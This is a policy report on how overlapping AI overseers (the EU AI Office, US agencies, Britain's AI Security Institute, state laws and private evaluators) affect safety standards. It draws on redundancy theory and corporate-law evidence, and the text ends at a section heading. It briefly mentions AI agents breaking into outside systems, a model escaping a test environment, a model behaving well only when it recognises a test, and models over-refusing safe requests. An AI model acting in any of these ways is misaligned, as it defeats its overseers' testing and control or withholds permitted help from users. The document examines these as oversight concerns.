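# Do Overlapping AI Oversight Bodies Lower or Raise Safety Standards?

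## Who oversees AI models, and two predictions about them

AI oversight means setting requirements for AI models, checking whether the models meet them, and acting when they do not. Until a few years ago, developers did most of this themselves. Since then, governments have passed laws, set up testing institutes and opened investigations, and a few private organisations have begun testing developers' models. Their roles overlap, so a single model can now be subject to a regulator in Brussels and a statute in California and be tested by a team in London, all with different requirements in some cases.

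In this report, an overseer is any body that sets, checks or enforces requirements on an AI model, including regulators, courts, government testing institutes and outside evaluators. Oversight overlaps when two or more overseers cover the same model, or the same behaviour of that model. Two predictions about how overlap affects safety rules are common. One is that developers will move towards the most lenient overseer, pushing the others to lower their standards. The other is that the strictest overseer's rule will become the rule for everyone.

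### One release, many overseers

Suppose a large developer based in California plans to release a new model worldwide on 15 December 2026.

The European Union is the first to oversee a model, starting while it is still in training. Its AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission once it knows it is building one of the most advanced models, and to assess and reduce the large-scale risks the model poses. The AI Office, a body within the Commission, has had the power to enforce these duties only since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office can demand information, seek access to a model to evaluate it, require measures that reduce risk, and impose fines. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission may fine a provider that ignores such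 a request. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

In practice, the Office starts by talking to the developer. If the developer offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares this procedure to settlements in EU competition law. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. In September, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*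 (2026) treats the remark as a new step in its public statements. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over such incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) adds that it was uncertain whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment. That uncertainty would not help the developer in this example, because it is putting its model on the European market.

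The US federal government also wants early access to the model. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order says it does not create a mandatory licensing requirement.

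Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to tell Anthropic in a letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards, according to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus. Later in June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount in practice to a licensing requirement. The Center is an advocacy group hostile to the administration, but it bases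 its account of GPT-5.6 on OpenAI's own announcement.

It is hard to establish how far this power reaches. The administration finished its framework in August, and in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still unreleased. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. (Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two pieces are one critic's view.) The safest reading is that Washington can delay the December release if it chooses, under conditions outsiders cannot check.

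The question about foreign governments matters to Britain, whose state-run AI Security Institute can test a model before release if the developer agrees. The Institute can publish its findings, but it cannot bind a developer or block a model. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the Institute until the administration had made sure that American systems were secure, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had by then declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. The administration has since dropped the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). If that report is right,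 a developer releasing a model in December could again invite the Institute to test it.

It could also invite private evaluators. METR, an American nonprofit, and Apollo Research, which began in London, test models for dangerous abilities and for behaviour such as deception. They have no legal powers, and what they can test and publish depends on their agreement with the developer.

Three American states have laws aimed at developers of this size, and only California's is in force on the release date. That law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will let the state fine developers for breaking similar duties from 1 January 2027, about two weeks after the release. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require outside audits from 2028. State lawmakers introduced over 1,200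 AI bills in 2025 and passed almost 150, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue systems (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026, *Mapping AI Policy*).

The last group of overseers enforces laws on other subjects, such as privacy and online safety, that can also apply to AI models. Privacy regulators in EU countries can order a company to stop processing personal data. Italy's regulator gave OpenAI such an order in March 2023, and ChatGPT was unavailable there for about four weeks. Britain's online-safety regulator, Ofcom, can fine a service up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to cut off access to it. Its remit includes chatbots that search the web or let users share content with one another.

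### The case for each prediction

The pessimistic prediction is a race to the bottom, in which overseers lower their standards to attract or keep those they oversee. Developers compete to release first, so a month of compulsory testing is a real disadvantage. They can also move an office, a legal seat or even the training of their next model more easily than a steelmaker can move a furnace. Governments want the investment and influence that come with a home industry. Once one government relaxes a rule to win a developer, its neighbours have to match the offer or risk losing their own firms, and the next round of bargaining starts from a lower standard. This can happen without anyone being careless, because each concession can look sensible given what the others have already done.

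Tshilidzi Marwala makes this case in United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026), with an example from early maritime trade. Merchants avoided a king's tax by docking a few miles along the coast, under another ruler. In Marwala's view, a developer that finds one country's safety audits too burdensome might likewise move its work to a laxer one, until avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. The example leaves out the second half of a race, in which the king cuts his tax to win the merchants back and the other ruler cuts further in reply. Marwala presents this as a danger and names no developer that has moved and no government that has lowered a standard to attract one.

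The optimistic prediction is an upward ratchet, in which strict standards spread to other places or overseers and governments seldom reverse them. For example, a baker might supply six schools, one of which bans nuts. Changing the recipe costs less than running a separate nut-free kitchen for that school, so all six get nut-free bread. The other five can then write the ban into their own contracts at no cost to anyone, and no head teacher will later want to be responsible for lifting it.

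A frontier model resembles the bread in some ways. Training one is very expensive, and the developer then serves the same model to customers everywhere. If regulators in the strictest large market require a test or a safeguard, applying it everywhere may be cheaper than maintaining two versions. A developer that has paid for it also has a reason to want its rivals under the same rule.

Anthropic's shutdown in June is a small example of the mechanism. An order about foreign nationals also cut off Americans, because the company could not separate the two groups. The restriction was lifted within three weeks, so it is a poor example of a ratchet. The Foreign Policy In Focus commentary attributes the reversal to comparable capabilities remaining available elsewhere, which is closer to what the pessimists would expect. However, the government got added safeguards in exchange for lifting the controls,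 which complicates that reading.

### Avoiding a rule, breaking it and leaving

The merchants' move along the coast is regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging where or how one operates so that a more lenient rule applies, without changing the conduct that the strict rule targeted. It is easy to confuse with two other responses to a strict rule. A country might, for example, require a month of outside testing for any model that a domestic company offers to the country's residents.

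- A developer that moves its headquarters abroad and goes on offering the untested model to the same residents has engaged in arbitrage. The rule no longer applies, and the residents face the same risk as before.
- A developer that stays and skips the test has simply broken the law. The rule still applies, and whether it works now depends on enforcement.
- A developer that stops offering the model to those residents has left the market. They lose the product, but the rule has kept the untested model away from them.

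People often cite all three as proof that strict rules fail, but only arbitrage shows that overlap itself has weakened a rule. The distinction is not always clear, since leaving the market resembles arbitrage if residents can still reach the withdrawn model through a foreign server.

A company is forum shopping when several bodies could decide the same matter and it picks the one it expects to rule in its favour. Unlike arbitrage, this does not require the company to move or reorganise anything.

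Governments can also remove an overlap through preemption, in which a higher government's law displaces a lower one's. In the United States, an executive order of 11 December 2025 directed White House advisers to seek a federal law that would preempt state AI laws (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Six months later the states were regulating AI more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws but also let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The draft is only a proposal, but it shows that preemption can come with either a weaker or a stronger federal rule.

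### Stricter is not the same as safer

Both predictions concern how demanding the rules are. Showing that a rule makes people safer requires separate evidence that it addresses a real danger, that developers follow it in substance, and that it does not cause a worse problem elsewhere.

The British episode shows how a government can tighten control over AI models without clearly improving safety. The White House's September request tightened control over unreleased models, on security grounds that may have been good, but it also obstructed a set of independent safety tests. The net effect on safety depends on how likely a leak was and what the testers would have found, neither of which is public.

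Strict rules can also make models worse. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that excessive restrictions could produce over-cautious models that refuse to discuss complex or sensitive subjects and so are less useful for teaching and research. They cite XSTest, a benchmark on which language models sometimes refused plainly safe requests that touched on a sensitive topic. This is evidence that over-caution happens, but not that regulation causes it, because developers train models to refuse for reasons of their own. Curl and Rozenshtein's point about hacking seems stronger to the extent that attack and defence draw on the same skills, because a rule that limits a model's offensive abilities may then limit its defensive ones too.

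Rules can also be relaxed without making people less safe. In July 2026 the EU amended its AI Act to delay some duties and to let the Commission limit the Act's application where a sector's own law already contains equivalent AI requirements. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the second change as a way to reduce duplicate obligations. If the sector's requirements really are equivalent, a maker of medical devices has less paperwork and patients keep the same protection. Otherwise, the change lowers the standard that the devices must meet.

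### Why evidence from other fields matters

AI oversight is too new to show which prediction is right. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers for four months, California's law has been in force for eleven, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect. In a race or a ratchet, several governments respond to one another's moves, which can take decades. Older fields of regulation have that history, but each resembles AI only in some respects.

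Company law is the classic place to look for a race to the bottom. An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders. Researchers can study what states do when companies choose freely among them, and whether this harms investors. But shareholders can pay less for a badly governed company or sell their shares, whereas someone harmed by an AI model may never have dealt with its developer.

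Product standards offer the best evidence on whether strict rules spread, because car and chemical makers have faced different rules in different markets for decades. But different versions of a physical product require separate production, while an AI developer can sometimes change what a model does in one country with a filter or a written instruction. A rule that would have led a carmaker to change every car may therefore lead an AI developer to change its model only where the rule applies.

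Courts and regulators that people can choose between show how decision-makers behave when being chosen brings them fees, prestige or a larger caseload. They are a weaker guide to overseers that gain nothing when a developer chooses them. Courts also mostly judge disputes about past events, whereas much of AI oversight concerns harms that may never occur.

Auditing is most relevant to private evaluators, because companies commonly choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. Studies of auditing can show how payment affects an inspector's judgement, and researchers have tested this in an experiment with pollution auditors in India. But auditors compare figures with a settled standard, while evaluators of AI models are still working out what to measure. A lenient result may therefore come from a weak test as easily as from a biased evaluator.

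## Choosing one overseer or answering to all of them

People who expect a race to the bottom tend to have company law in mind, where a firm can pick one state's law and ignore the other forty-nine. Those who expect standards to ratchet up tend to think of carmakers, which usually have to satisfy the regulators of every country they sell in.

In a choose-one overlap, the developer needs approval from only one of several overseers and picks which one. In an answer-to-all overlap, the developer must meet every overseer's requirements. "Approval" includes an overseer's decision not to act, because most AI laws so far let developers release models without asking permission.

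Whether an overlap is choose-one or answer-to-all depends on what happens when one overseer objects to a release and the others do not. If the developer can lawfully ignore the objection, the overlap is choose-one. If it must satisfy the objector or lose something the objector controls, such as access to a market, the overlap is answer-to-all. By this test, the December release is mostly answer-to-all, because the EU's AI Office can request a recall even if California accepts the developer's paperwork. The test works best on one requirement at a time, since a developer might have to answer to every overseer on incident reports but still be able to choose who tests its model.

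Lawyers usually classify overlaps differently. Building on a 2006 article about overlapping jurisdiction, Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, distinguishes four possible schemes by whether more than one agency has authority over a subject and whether the agencies together cover all of it. In one scheme, two agencies share authority over part of the subject while neither clearly covers another part, so having several overseers does not rule out gaps. The EU's AI Act may leave a gap of this kind, because it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment.

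### Hard cases

Under mutual recognition, authorities accept one another's approvals. This creates a choose-one overlap for whatever the approval covers, if the developer can pick where to apply. If the law assigns each developer to the authority where it is headquartered, the developer can choose only by moving its headquarters. An authority may also recognise a foreign approval but keep the power to suspend a product it later finds dangerous. The developer then chooses one overseer for approval and answers to all of them afterwards. Equivalence clauses, which some state AI laws contain, also give developers a choice, but this is fairly harmless if the other authority's rule is just as demanding.

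Voluntary codes fit neither definition, because a developer can decline them all. Signing matters more when a law gives it legal effect. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer that signs the official code of practice can use it to show compliance, while one that does not sign has to show compliance another way. The AI Office oversees the developer in either case, so the developer is choosing only how to prove compliance. If regulators accepted any of several competing private codes, that would be a choose-one overlap.

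Some overseers can only publish findings. Nobody needs approval from Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, so it too falls outside both definitions. Its effect depends on who acts on its findings and who controls the testing. If a regulator with legal powers acts on the findings, the Institute gives an answer-to-all system another chance to catch a fault. But if the developer decides who tests the model and whether the results are published, it can end up using a favourable report as the only clearance it needs.

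A regulator can usually block a model only in its own market. A developer that releases a model in three countries with one regulator each may therefore have three overseers, while each country's residents have only one unless the developer withdraws the model everywhere or the regulators act on one another's findings.

### How many faults three overseers catch

The classic defence of duplication is a 1969 article by the political scientist Martin Landau, *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. Landau argued against administrators who wanted to give each task to a single unit with no backup, a design that works only if every unit is perfectly reliable. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that a system with enough spare parts can be more reliable than any one of them. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?*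 (2022), Landau stresses how little redundancy this can require, since the probability of failure falls exponentially as an organisation adds spare parts. He also thought that an organisation with the bare minimum of parts could not detect its own errors, as quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

Whether overseers deliver that gain depends on how their verdicts combine. Suppose three overseers test a model with a dangerous fault. Each has a 0.5 probability of catching it, independent of whether the others do. If any one of them can block the release, the fault gets through only when all three miss it, so they stop it with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If the same overseers run the same tests but one clearance is enough for release, they stop the fault only when all three catch it, which has a probability of 0.5³ = 0.125.

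The figure of 0.125 assumes that the developer can try a second and a third overseer after a refusal, or can guess beforehand which one will miss the fault. If the developer has to pick blindly and accept the verdict, the probability that the fault is caught rises to 0.5. A choose-one system therefore catches many more faults if a refusal is final.

Overseers also make the opposite mistake and object to safe models. Suppose each does so with probability 0.1, again independently.

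| Rule for release | Share of faulty models it stops | Share of safe models it stops |
|---|---|---|
| One overseer decides | 50% | 10% |
| Any one of three can block | 87.5% | 27.1% |
| One clearance out of three is enough | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| Two of three must object | 50% | 2.8% |

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, worked out when each kind of mistake matters more. In their terms, a "polyarchy" accepts a project if either of two reviewers likes it, and a "hierarchy" accepts it only if both do. These match choose-one and answer-to-all overlap. Let *a* be the share of models that are safe, *x₁* the gain from releasing a safe model and *x₂* the loss from releasing a faulty one. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be the chances that a single reviewer clears a safe model and a faulty one. Requiring both clearances is better when

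*a x₁ p₁(1 − p₁) < (1 − a) x₂ p₂(1 − p₂)*.

The two arrangements give different results only when the reviewers disagree, and each *p*(1 − *p*) is half the chance of a disagreement. The condition therefore determines whether a model they disagree about is, on average, worth releasing. With the error rates above and one model in twenty faulty, answer-to-all is better if a faulty release does more than about seven times as much harm as a safe release does good. Harm that large is plausible if the fault helps someone build a weapon, but unlikely if it makes a chatbot rude.

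Adding reviewers without limit would not solve the problem either. Acquisition Talk calculates that a process with a hundred steps, each 99% reliable, succeeds only 36.6% of the time if every step has to go right. A safe model would have the same chance of approval if it faced a hundred reviewers who were each 99% reliable and could each block it.

Sah and Stiglitz show that mixed arrangements can reduce both mistakes at once. For example, six overseers could sit in two panels of three, where a panel approves a model only if all its members agree and the developer needs approval from only one panel. At the error rates in the table, this would stop about 77% of faulty models and 7% of safe ones, which is better than a single overseer on both counts. But it takes six overseers, and Sah and Stiglitz say that cost is what prevents near-perfect screening. Their basic model also omits the effect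 of the acceptance rule on which projects people submit, which they list as an extension. A developer that knows it can shop around for a clearance has less reason to fix a doubtful model before submitting it.

### When overseers share a blind spot

All of this arithmetic assumes that the overseers' test results are independent. If the three overseers run identical tests, they all catch a fault or all miss it, and the probability of stopping it is 0.5 under either kind of overlap. If their tests always agree on half of all faults and are independent on the rest, the probability of stopping a fault when answering to all three falls from 0.875 to about 0.69.

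*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) examines how aviation regulators rely on the assumption that backup systems fail independently. Experts had thought it impossible for the DC-10 airliner to lose all three of its hydraulic systems, but in 1989 a tail engine burst in flight and disabled all of them at once.

Overseers of AI models can all miss the same problem if they use the same public benchmarks, rely on the same documents from the developer, or hire from the same small pool of specialists. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could fool them all. A second overseer is therefore most useful when it looks for different things or has a different kind of access, though its demands are also most likely to annoy the developer in those cases.

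However, independent tests help only when the developer can't avoid an overseer that objects. If the developer can choose its overseer, varied tests give it more chances to find one that its model passes. Making the tests identical raises the probability of stopping the fault from 0.125 to 0.5.

### When each overseer relies on the others

An overseer may also test less carefully because it expects somebody else to find the problem. Gersen describes an arrangement in American financial law that lets the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission each enforce certain rules made by the other. Because enforcement is expensive, each agency might prefer that the other pay for it, and a rule that a single agency would have enforced could go unenforced.

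An invented example shows how this could happen with the three overseers. Each values catching the fault at 100. Careful testing costs an overseer 25 and raises its chance of catching the fault from 0.2 to 0.5. An overseer working alone gains 30 from testing carefully, which is more than the cost, so it does. If two careless colleagues join it, its care makes a difference only when both of them miss the fault, which happens 64% of the time. The gain falls to 19.2, which is less than the cost, so the overseer stops testing carefully too. If both colleagues were careful, the gain would fall further, to 7.5.

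If each of the three overseers catches the fault with probability 0.2 and any of them can block, together they stop it with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, which is slightly worse than one diligent overseer. They would have to slacken a lot for this to happen, since three overseers still do better than one diligent overseer unless each one's probability falls below about 0.21.

Choose-one overlap is more fragile. An overseer's care matters only if both the others also catch the fault, because if either misses it, the developer uses that overseer's clearance. With two careless colleagues, being careful is worth 1.2 instead of 19.2. When other overseers are careless, an overseer's own work becomes more valuable if any objection counts, but nearly worthless if one clearance is enough. Standards can therefore slip under choose-one overlap even if no overseer gains anything by being chosen.

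The example assumes that overseers care only whether somebody catches the fault. An agency that expects blame for its own misses has more reason to be diligent. Gersen notes that a legislature can use rivalry to encourage diligence, by moving authority to whichever agency has built up expertise. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work for taking agencies' behaviour as given, and builds a game-theoretic model in which agencies choose their effort and may disagree with the politicians above them. Citing this model and other work, Gersen warns that both agencies may shirk if a legislature can observe outcomes but not effort. Oversight of AI models seems open to this problem, because when a release goes smoothly, outsiders can rarely tell whether the testing was good or the model was harmless to begin with.

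Free riding can even make several reviewers do a worse job than one. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* reaches that conclusion about legislation that must pass several bodies, each of which pays close attention only some of the time. Occasionally a bad measure passes because none of them was paying close attention.

Laboratory studies of double-checking are more encouraging. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested people on searching 320 images for a rare letter, to imitate breast-cancer screening. In the first experiment, the second member of each pair could not see what the first had marked. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets and pairs found 70.9%, a little above the 64.9% that two independent solo searchers would find. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 against 1.6 for people working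 alone.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that appeared to come from a very reliable partner. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly more than the second inspectors. The pairs still found far more than solo inspectors did. Cymek also reviews a worse result from a simulated chemical plant, where two people monitoring an automated system at the same time checked no more of its decisions between them than one person did alone.

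Lost effort can be hard to detect. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) reports an experiment in which 42 students inspected circuit boards, either alone or after a robot had apparently checked them. The robot missed five defects near the end. Students checking after it found 3.3 of the five on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups examined almost the whole surface of each board and took their time, so the students checking after the robot were probably paying less attention. A record of the hours an overseer spent or the tests it ran might not reveal that it had relied on another overseer's verdict.

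These were small experiments on volunteers, who faced no budgetary or political pressure. But the results suggest that a second check usually adds something, and that it is sensible to withhold the first overseer's results from the second until both have finished.

A debate about guards at nuclear plants reached a similar conclusion. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, argued that extra guards could make a plant less secure through shared errors, shirking, and riskier behaviour by people who feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these effects, though a simulation shows only what its assumptions imply. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, cites interviews suggesting that larger guard forces did have harmful side effects at some American plants after 2001. Bunn's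 reply, which also applies to overseers, is that such effects are a reason to plan the size of a guard force carefully but do not show that more guards bring no substantial benefit.

### Duplicated work, contradictory demands and blame

Even diligent and independent overseers burden the firms they oversee and one another. Gersen lists duplicated monitoring, the expense of coordination, confusion about who is responsible, and conflicts that somebody, often a court, has to settle.

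The evidence on duplicated work comes from outside AI. In *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied public-private partnerships in China, in which contractors deal with several government bodies. More redundancy among these bodies was associated with higher compliance costs for contractors, though the relationship was not linear. The study measured the costs of overlap to firms, so it doesn't show whether the extra checks prevented enough harm to be worth it.

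Contradictory demands are worse than duplicated ones, because a firm cannot meet them by spending more. The agencies may not know whose rule applies. The Federalist Society's *"Agency vs. Agency," and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* gives the example of two American regulators, one for energy and one for commodity futures, that went to court over which of them had jurisdiction. An AI developer would face a similar conflict if a safety regulator told it to keep users' conversations for investigating incidents and a privacy regulator told it to delete them.

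Coordination is the usual remedy for overlap. Freeman and Rossi (2012), writing about American agencies that regulate the same field, conclude that it can cut costs for government and business while keeping the benefits of overlap, including competition between agencies. In safety testing, agencies can save the developer trouble at little risk by agreeing on definitions and deadlines. But if they also agree on a single test, they lose the benefit of a second, independent one.

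The best empirical work on many overseers sharing one subject concerns the United States Congress. After the attacks of September 2001, an official commission urged Congress to concentrate oversight of homeland security in one committee per chamber, but the new Department of Homeland Security ended up answering to 108 committees and subcommittees. For *Influencing the Bureaucracy*, Clinton, Lewis and Selin (2014) surveyed officials who ran federal programmes in 2007 and 2008, asking how much influence Congress and the White House had over their agency's policy. A third responded, giving 2,225 responses from 128 agencies and bureaus. The more committees oversaw an agency, the less influence its officials said Congress had relative to the White House.

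The study is a limited guide to AI. It records officials' impressions during one period, when Congress and the president came from opposing parties, and it measures influence rather than the quality of decisions. Still, the explanation that Clinton and colleagues discuss is relevant. A president can act alone, while committees usually have to agree on a response, and each may leave the effort to others. A large AI developer also presents a single position. Having many overseers is therefore likely to do more harm when they can act only together than when each can impose a fine or a recall.

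Overlaps are not necessarily designed to improve safety. In *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy*, Doran attributes much of the duplication in American government to the committee system in Congress. Congress added more overlap in 2010, even though critics had blamed overlap for the financial crisis.

### What a strict rule costs the developer

Overseers' rules also affect people elsewhere through the developer's calculations of cost and revenue. In an invented example, a developer earns revenue of 40, 30 and 30 in three markets. Those markets' rules cost 1%, 5% and 12%, respectively, of the revenue from any market where the developer applies them, and meeting the strictest rule also satisfies the other two.

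If approval in any one market counted in all three, the developer would choose the 1% rule and pay 1. If it must answer to all three, it can sell one version that meets the strictest rule everywhere, which costs 12, or a separate version in each market, which costs 0.4 + 1.5 + 3.6 = 5.5. The second option is 6.5 cheaper, so the developer splits the product if the extra cost of running separate versions is less than 6.5. A product's divisibility is how easily it can be split this way, and most of the evidence on it comes from product standards.

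The developer could also make one version for the strictest market and another that meets the 5% rule for the other two, for 7.1 plus the cost of running one extra version. This is the cheapest choice if each extra version costs between 1.6 and 4.9. The 5% rule then spreads to the most lenient market, while the strictest rule affects only its own market.

Testing works differently, because a developer can test a model once and sell it everywhere. If the three markets require one-off tests costing 2, 5 and 9, and the most thorough test satisfies all three, a developer selling in every market pays 9. Making separate versions saves nothing. The developer can save only by leaving the strictest market, which cuts the bill to 5. Leaving makes sense only if its profit there before testing is less than 4, or about 13% of revenue in that market. If no test can substitute for another, the total bill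 is 16 and leaving saves 9, so the developer would leave unless its profit margin there before testing were above 30%. Duplicated testing can therefore drive a model out of a market when a single test of the same rigour would not.

A developer that tests a model thoroughly for one strict market learns about the model it sells in all of them, but it does not have to use that knowledge everywhere. If the test reveals a fault, the developer can retrain the model, which protects every customer, or add a filter that runs only in the strict market, which leaves the fault in place for everyone else.

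## The race-to-the-bottom argument and the evidence from company law

An American company can file its charter, the document that creates it, in any state, and that state's law then governs its managers and shareholders. Lawyers call this rule the internal affairs doctrine. For example, a restaurant chain that operates only in Ohio can be a Delaware company. If its shareholders accuse the directors of enriching themselves, Delaware law applies, while Ohio law still covers the chain's kitchens and wages.

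This is an almost pure case of choose-one overlap, confined to one subject. According to *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (Romano, 2014), Delaware has led the market for charters for a century. In 1974 William Cary, a law professor who had run the federal securities regulator, argued that Delaware attracted companies by favouring managers at shareholders' expense. He called the result a "race for the bottom", and lawyers and economists have argued about it ever since.

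### The argument in four premises

Cary's conclusion does not follow from free choice alone. It needs four premises:

1. Companies can choose and change their state cheaply.
2. A state gains when companies choose it.
3. The people who choose want a different law from the one that would best serve the people it protects.
4. The protected people can neither veto the choice nor make the choosers pay for it.

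If reincorporating in another state were expensive, a state could keep strict rules without losing companies. If a state earned nothing from charters, it would have no reason to attract companies. If managers and shareholders wanted the same law, competition between states would tend to improve the law. And if shareholders could refuse a bad law, or pay less for shares governed by it, managers who chose that law would be worse off.

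Hardly anyone disputes that companies can choose where to incorporate easily and cheaply. A company pays a small filing fee to incorporate and needs little more than a board proposal and a shareholder vote to move later. Yet companies have not shopped around much. Romano notes that most companies going public incorporate either in their home state or in Delaware. Bebchuk and Hamdani (2002), in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk*, doubted that any state was seriously competing with Delaware for companies that incorporate outside their home state.

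### What a state gains from a charter

Delaware's annual franchise tax has supplied at least a fifth of the state's tax revenue since 1992, by Romano's figures. Harvard Law School's *Harvard Law Experts Call for New Federal Law* reports an estimate that Delaware gains about $3,000 for each household of four.

States other than Delaware gain almost nothing from attracting incorporations, according to *The Myth of State Competition in Corporate Law* (Kahan and Kamar, 2002). The paper calculates what each state would collect annually from a hypothetical public company with $600 million in assets and no business in the state. Delaware would receive $150,000, Georgia $5,000, Nevada $85 and Texas nothing. Nevada, supposedly Delaware's leading rival, earned only about $26,200 a year in fees from out-of-state public companies.

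Charters also bring work to local lawyers, but Kahan and Kamar estimated Delaware lawyers' extra revenue in 2001 at $227 million, about as much as one large law firm earned. Much of that money paid for the lawyers' time and offices, so the profit was smaller. Kahan and Kamar concluded that Delaware was the only state making a serious effort to attract public companies.

Romano replies that states compete defensively, revising their company law to keep local businesses from leaving, and that Delaware has to stay alert because a rival could always enter the market. Kahan and Kamar had already answered the first point, objecting that a state which earns nothing from charters has even less reason to defend the few it has. On the second, Romano writes that Kahan and Kamar do not question the absence of significant barriers to entry, but they name such barriers in their article as part of the reason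 other states stay out.

Nevada's records suggest that a state may compete even when little direct revenue is at stake. In 1987 a state senator, William Raggio, told a committee that wider immunity for directors was essential if Nevada was to remain a leading state for incorporation. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *In Nevada, Controlling Shareholders Are Off the Hook* quotes his testimony as evidence that officials meant the law to attract companies. Kahan and Kamar's figures explain why most states did not compete, but a race needs only two or three serious competitors. Kahan and Kamar also accepted that stronger competition could develop later.

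Roe (2003) argues in *Delaware's Competition* that the main pressure on Delaware comes from the federal government, not from the other states that both sides had focused on. The federal government can take over an issue once it becomes important enough. That would limit how far a race could go, since a state that did too much to please managers might lose control of the issue altogether.

### Managers choose and shareholders pay

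Cary assumed that managers choose the state in which a company incorporates, and that states therefore write law to suit managers. Ralph Winter, another law professor, answered in 1977 that investors pay less for shares in a company incorporated under law that lets managers cheat them. The company then finds it harder to raise money, and either fails or becomes a cheap target for a buyer who will replace the managers. On this view, managers protect their jobs by choosing the law that makes the company most valuable, so states race to the top.

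An invented example shows where Winter's reply works and where it fails. A founder owns all of a company that is worth 100 under strict law. Lax law would let her divert 4 to herself but would reduce the value of the shares by 6. If she adopts lax law before selling 80% of the shares, buyers pay 75.2 instead of 80. Her remaining shares are worth 18.8, so with the 4 she diverts she ends up with 98, compared with 100 under strict law. If she sells the shares first and then switches to lax law, she loses 1.2 on her remaining shares but diverts 4, for a net gain of 2.8, while the other shareholders lose 4.8.

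Share prices therefore constrain a company's choice of state when it first sells shares. They do much less to prevent a later move, or to stop a state from relaxing the law for companies already incorporated there, unless investors expected the change. Shareholders can vote against a move, but they cannot vote on a change in the state's law. They also cannot start a move to a stricter state if managers prefer to stay.

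Winter's other safeguard is the threat of a takeover, and states can weaken that too. From the mid-1980s, most states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder. *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell, 2002) reviews studies finding that such laws almost never raise the value of companies and often lower it. In one of them, share prices fell by an average of about 0.3% when news of a proposed law first appeared.

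Bebchuk and Cohen found that states with more antitakeover laws kept more of their local companies and attracted more from elsewhere, the opposite of what we would expect if competition rewarded good law. Among 6,530 public companies at the end of 1999, California, which had no such laws, kept only 22% of the companies headquartered there, while Indiana and Wisconsin, which had all five standard kinds, kept about 70%. After adjusting for differences between companies and states, they estimated that states with all five kinds kept 49% of their local companies and would have kept 23% without them.

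Even the three states with the most extreme laws, Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania, were not clearly hurt by them. Guhan Subramanian, using the same approach, found that these states were hurt. Bebchuk and Cohen reproduced his result, but it disappeared once they separated the different types of law and adjusted for other features of each state.

This is the best evidence for Cary's side in the older research, because it examines what states gain from a law that shareholders dislike. But it compares states at a single date. Romano and other defenders of competition argue that many of these laws came from lobbying by local companies that feared a takeover. A state where local companies have that much influence might also keep them for other reasons, in which case the laws would explain less of the gap between states.

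### Whether a Delaware charter makes a company more valuable

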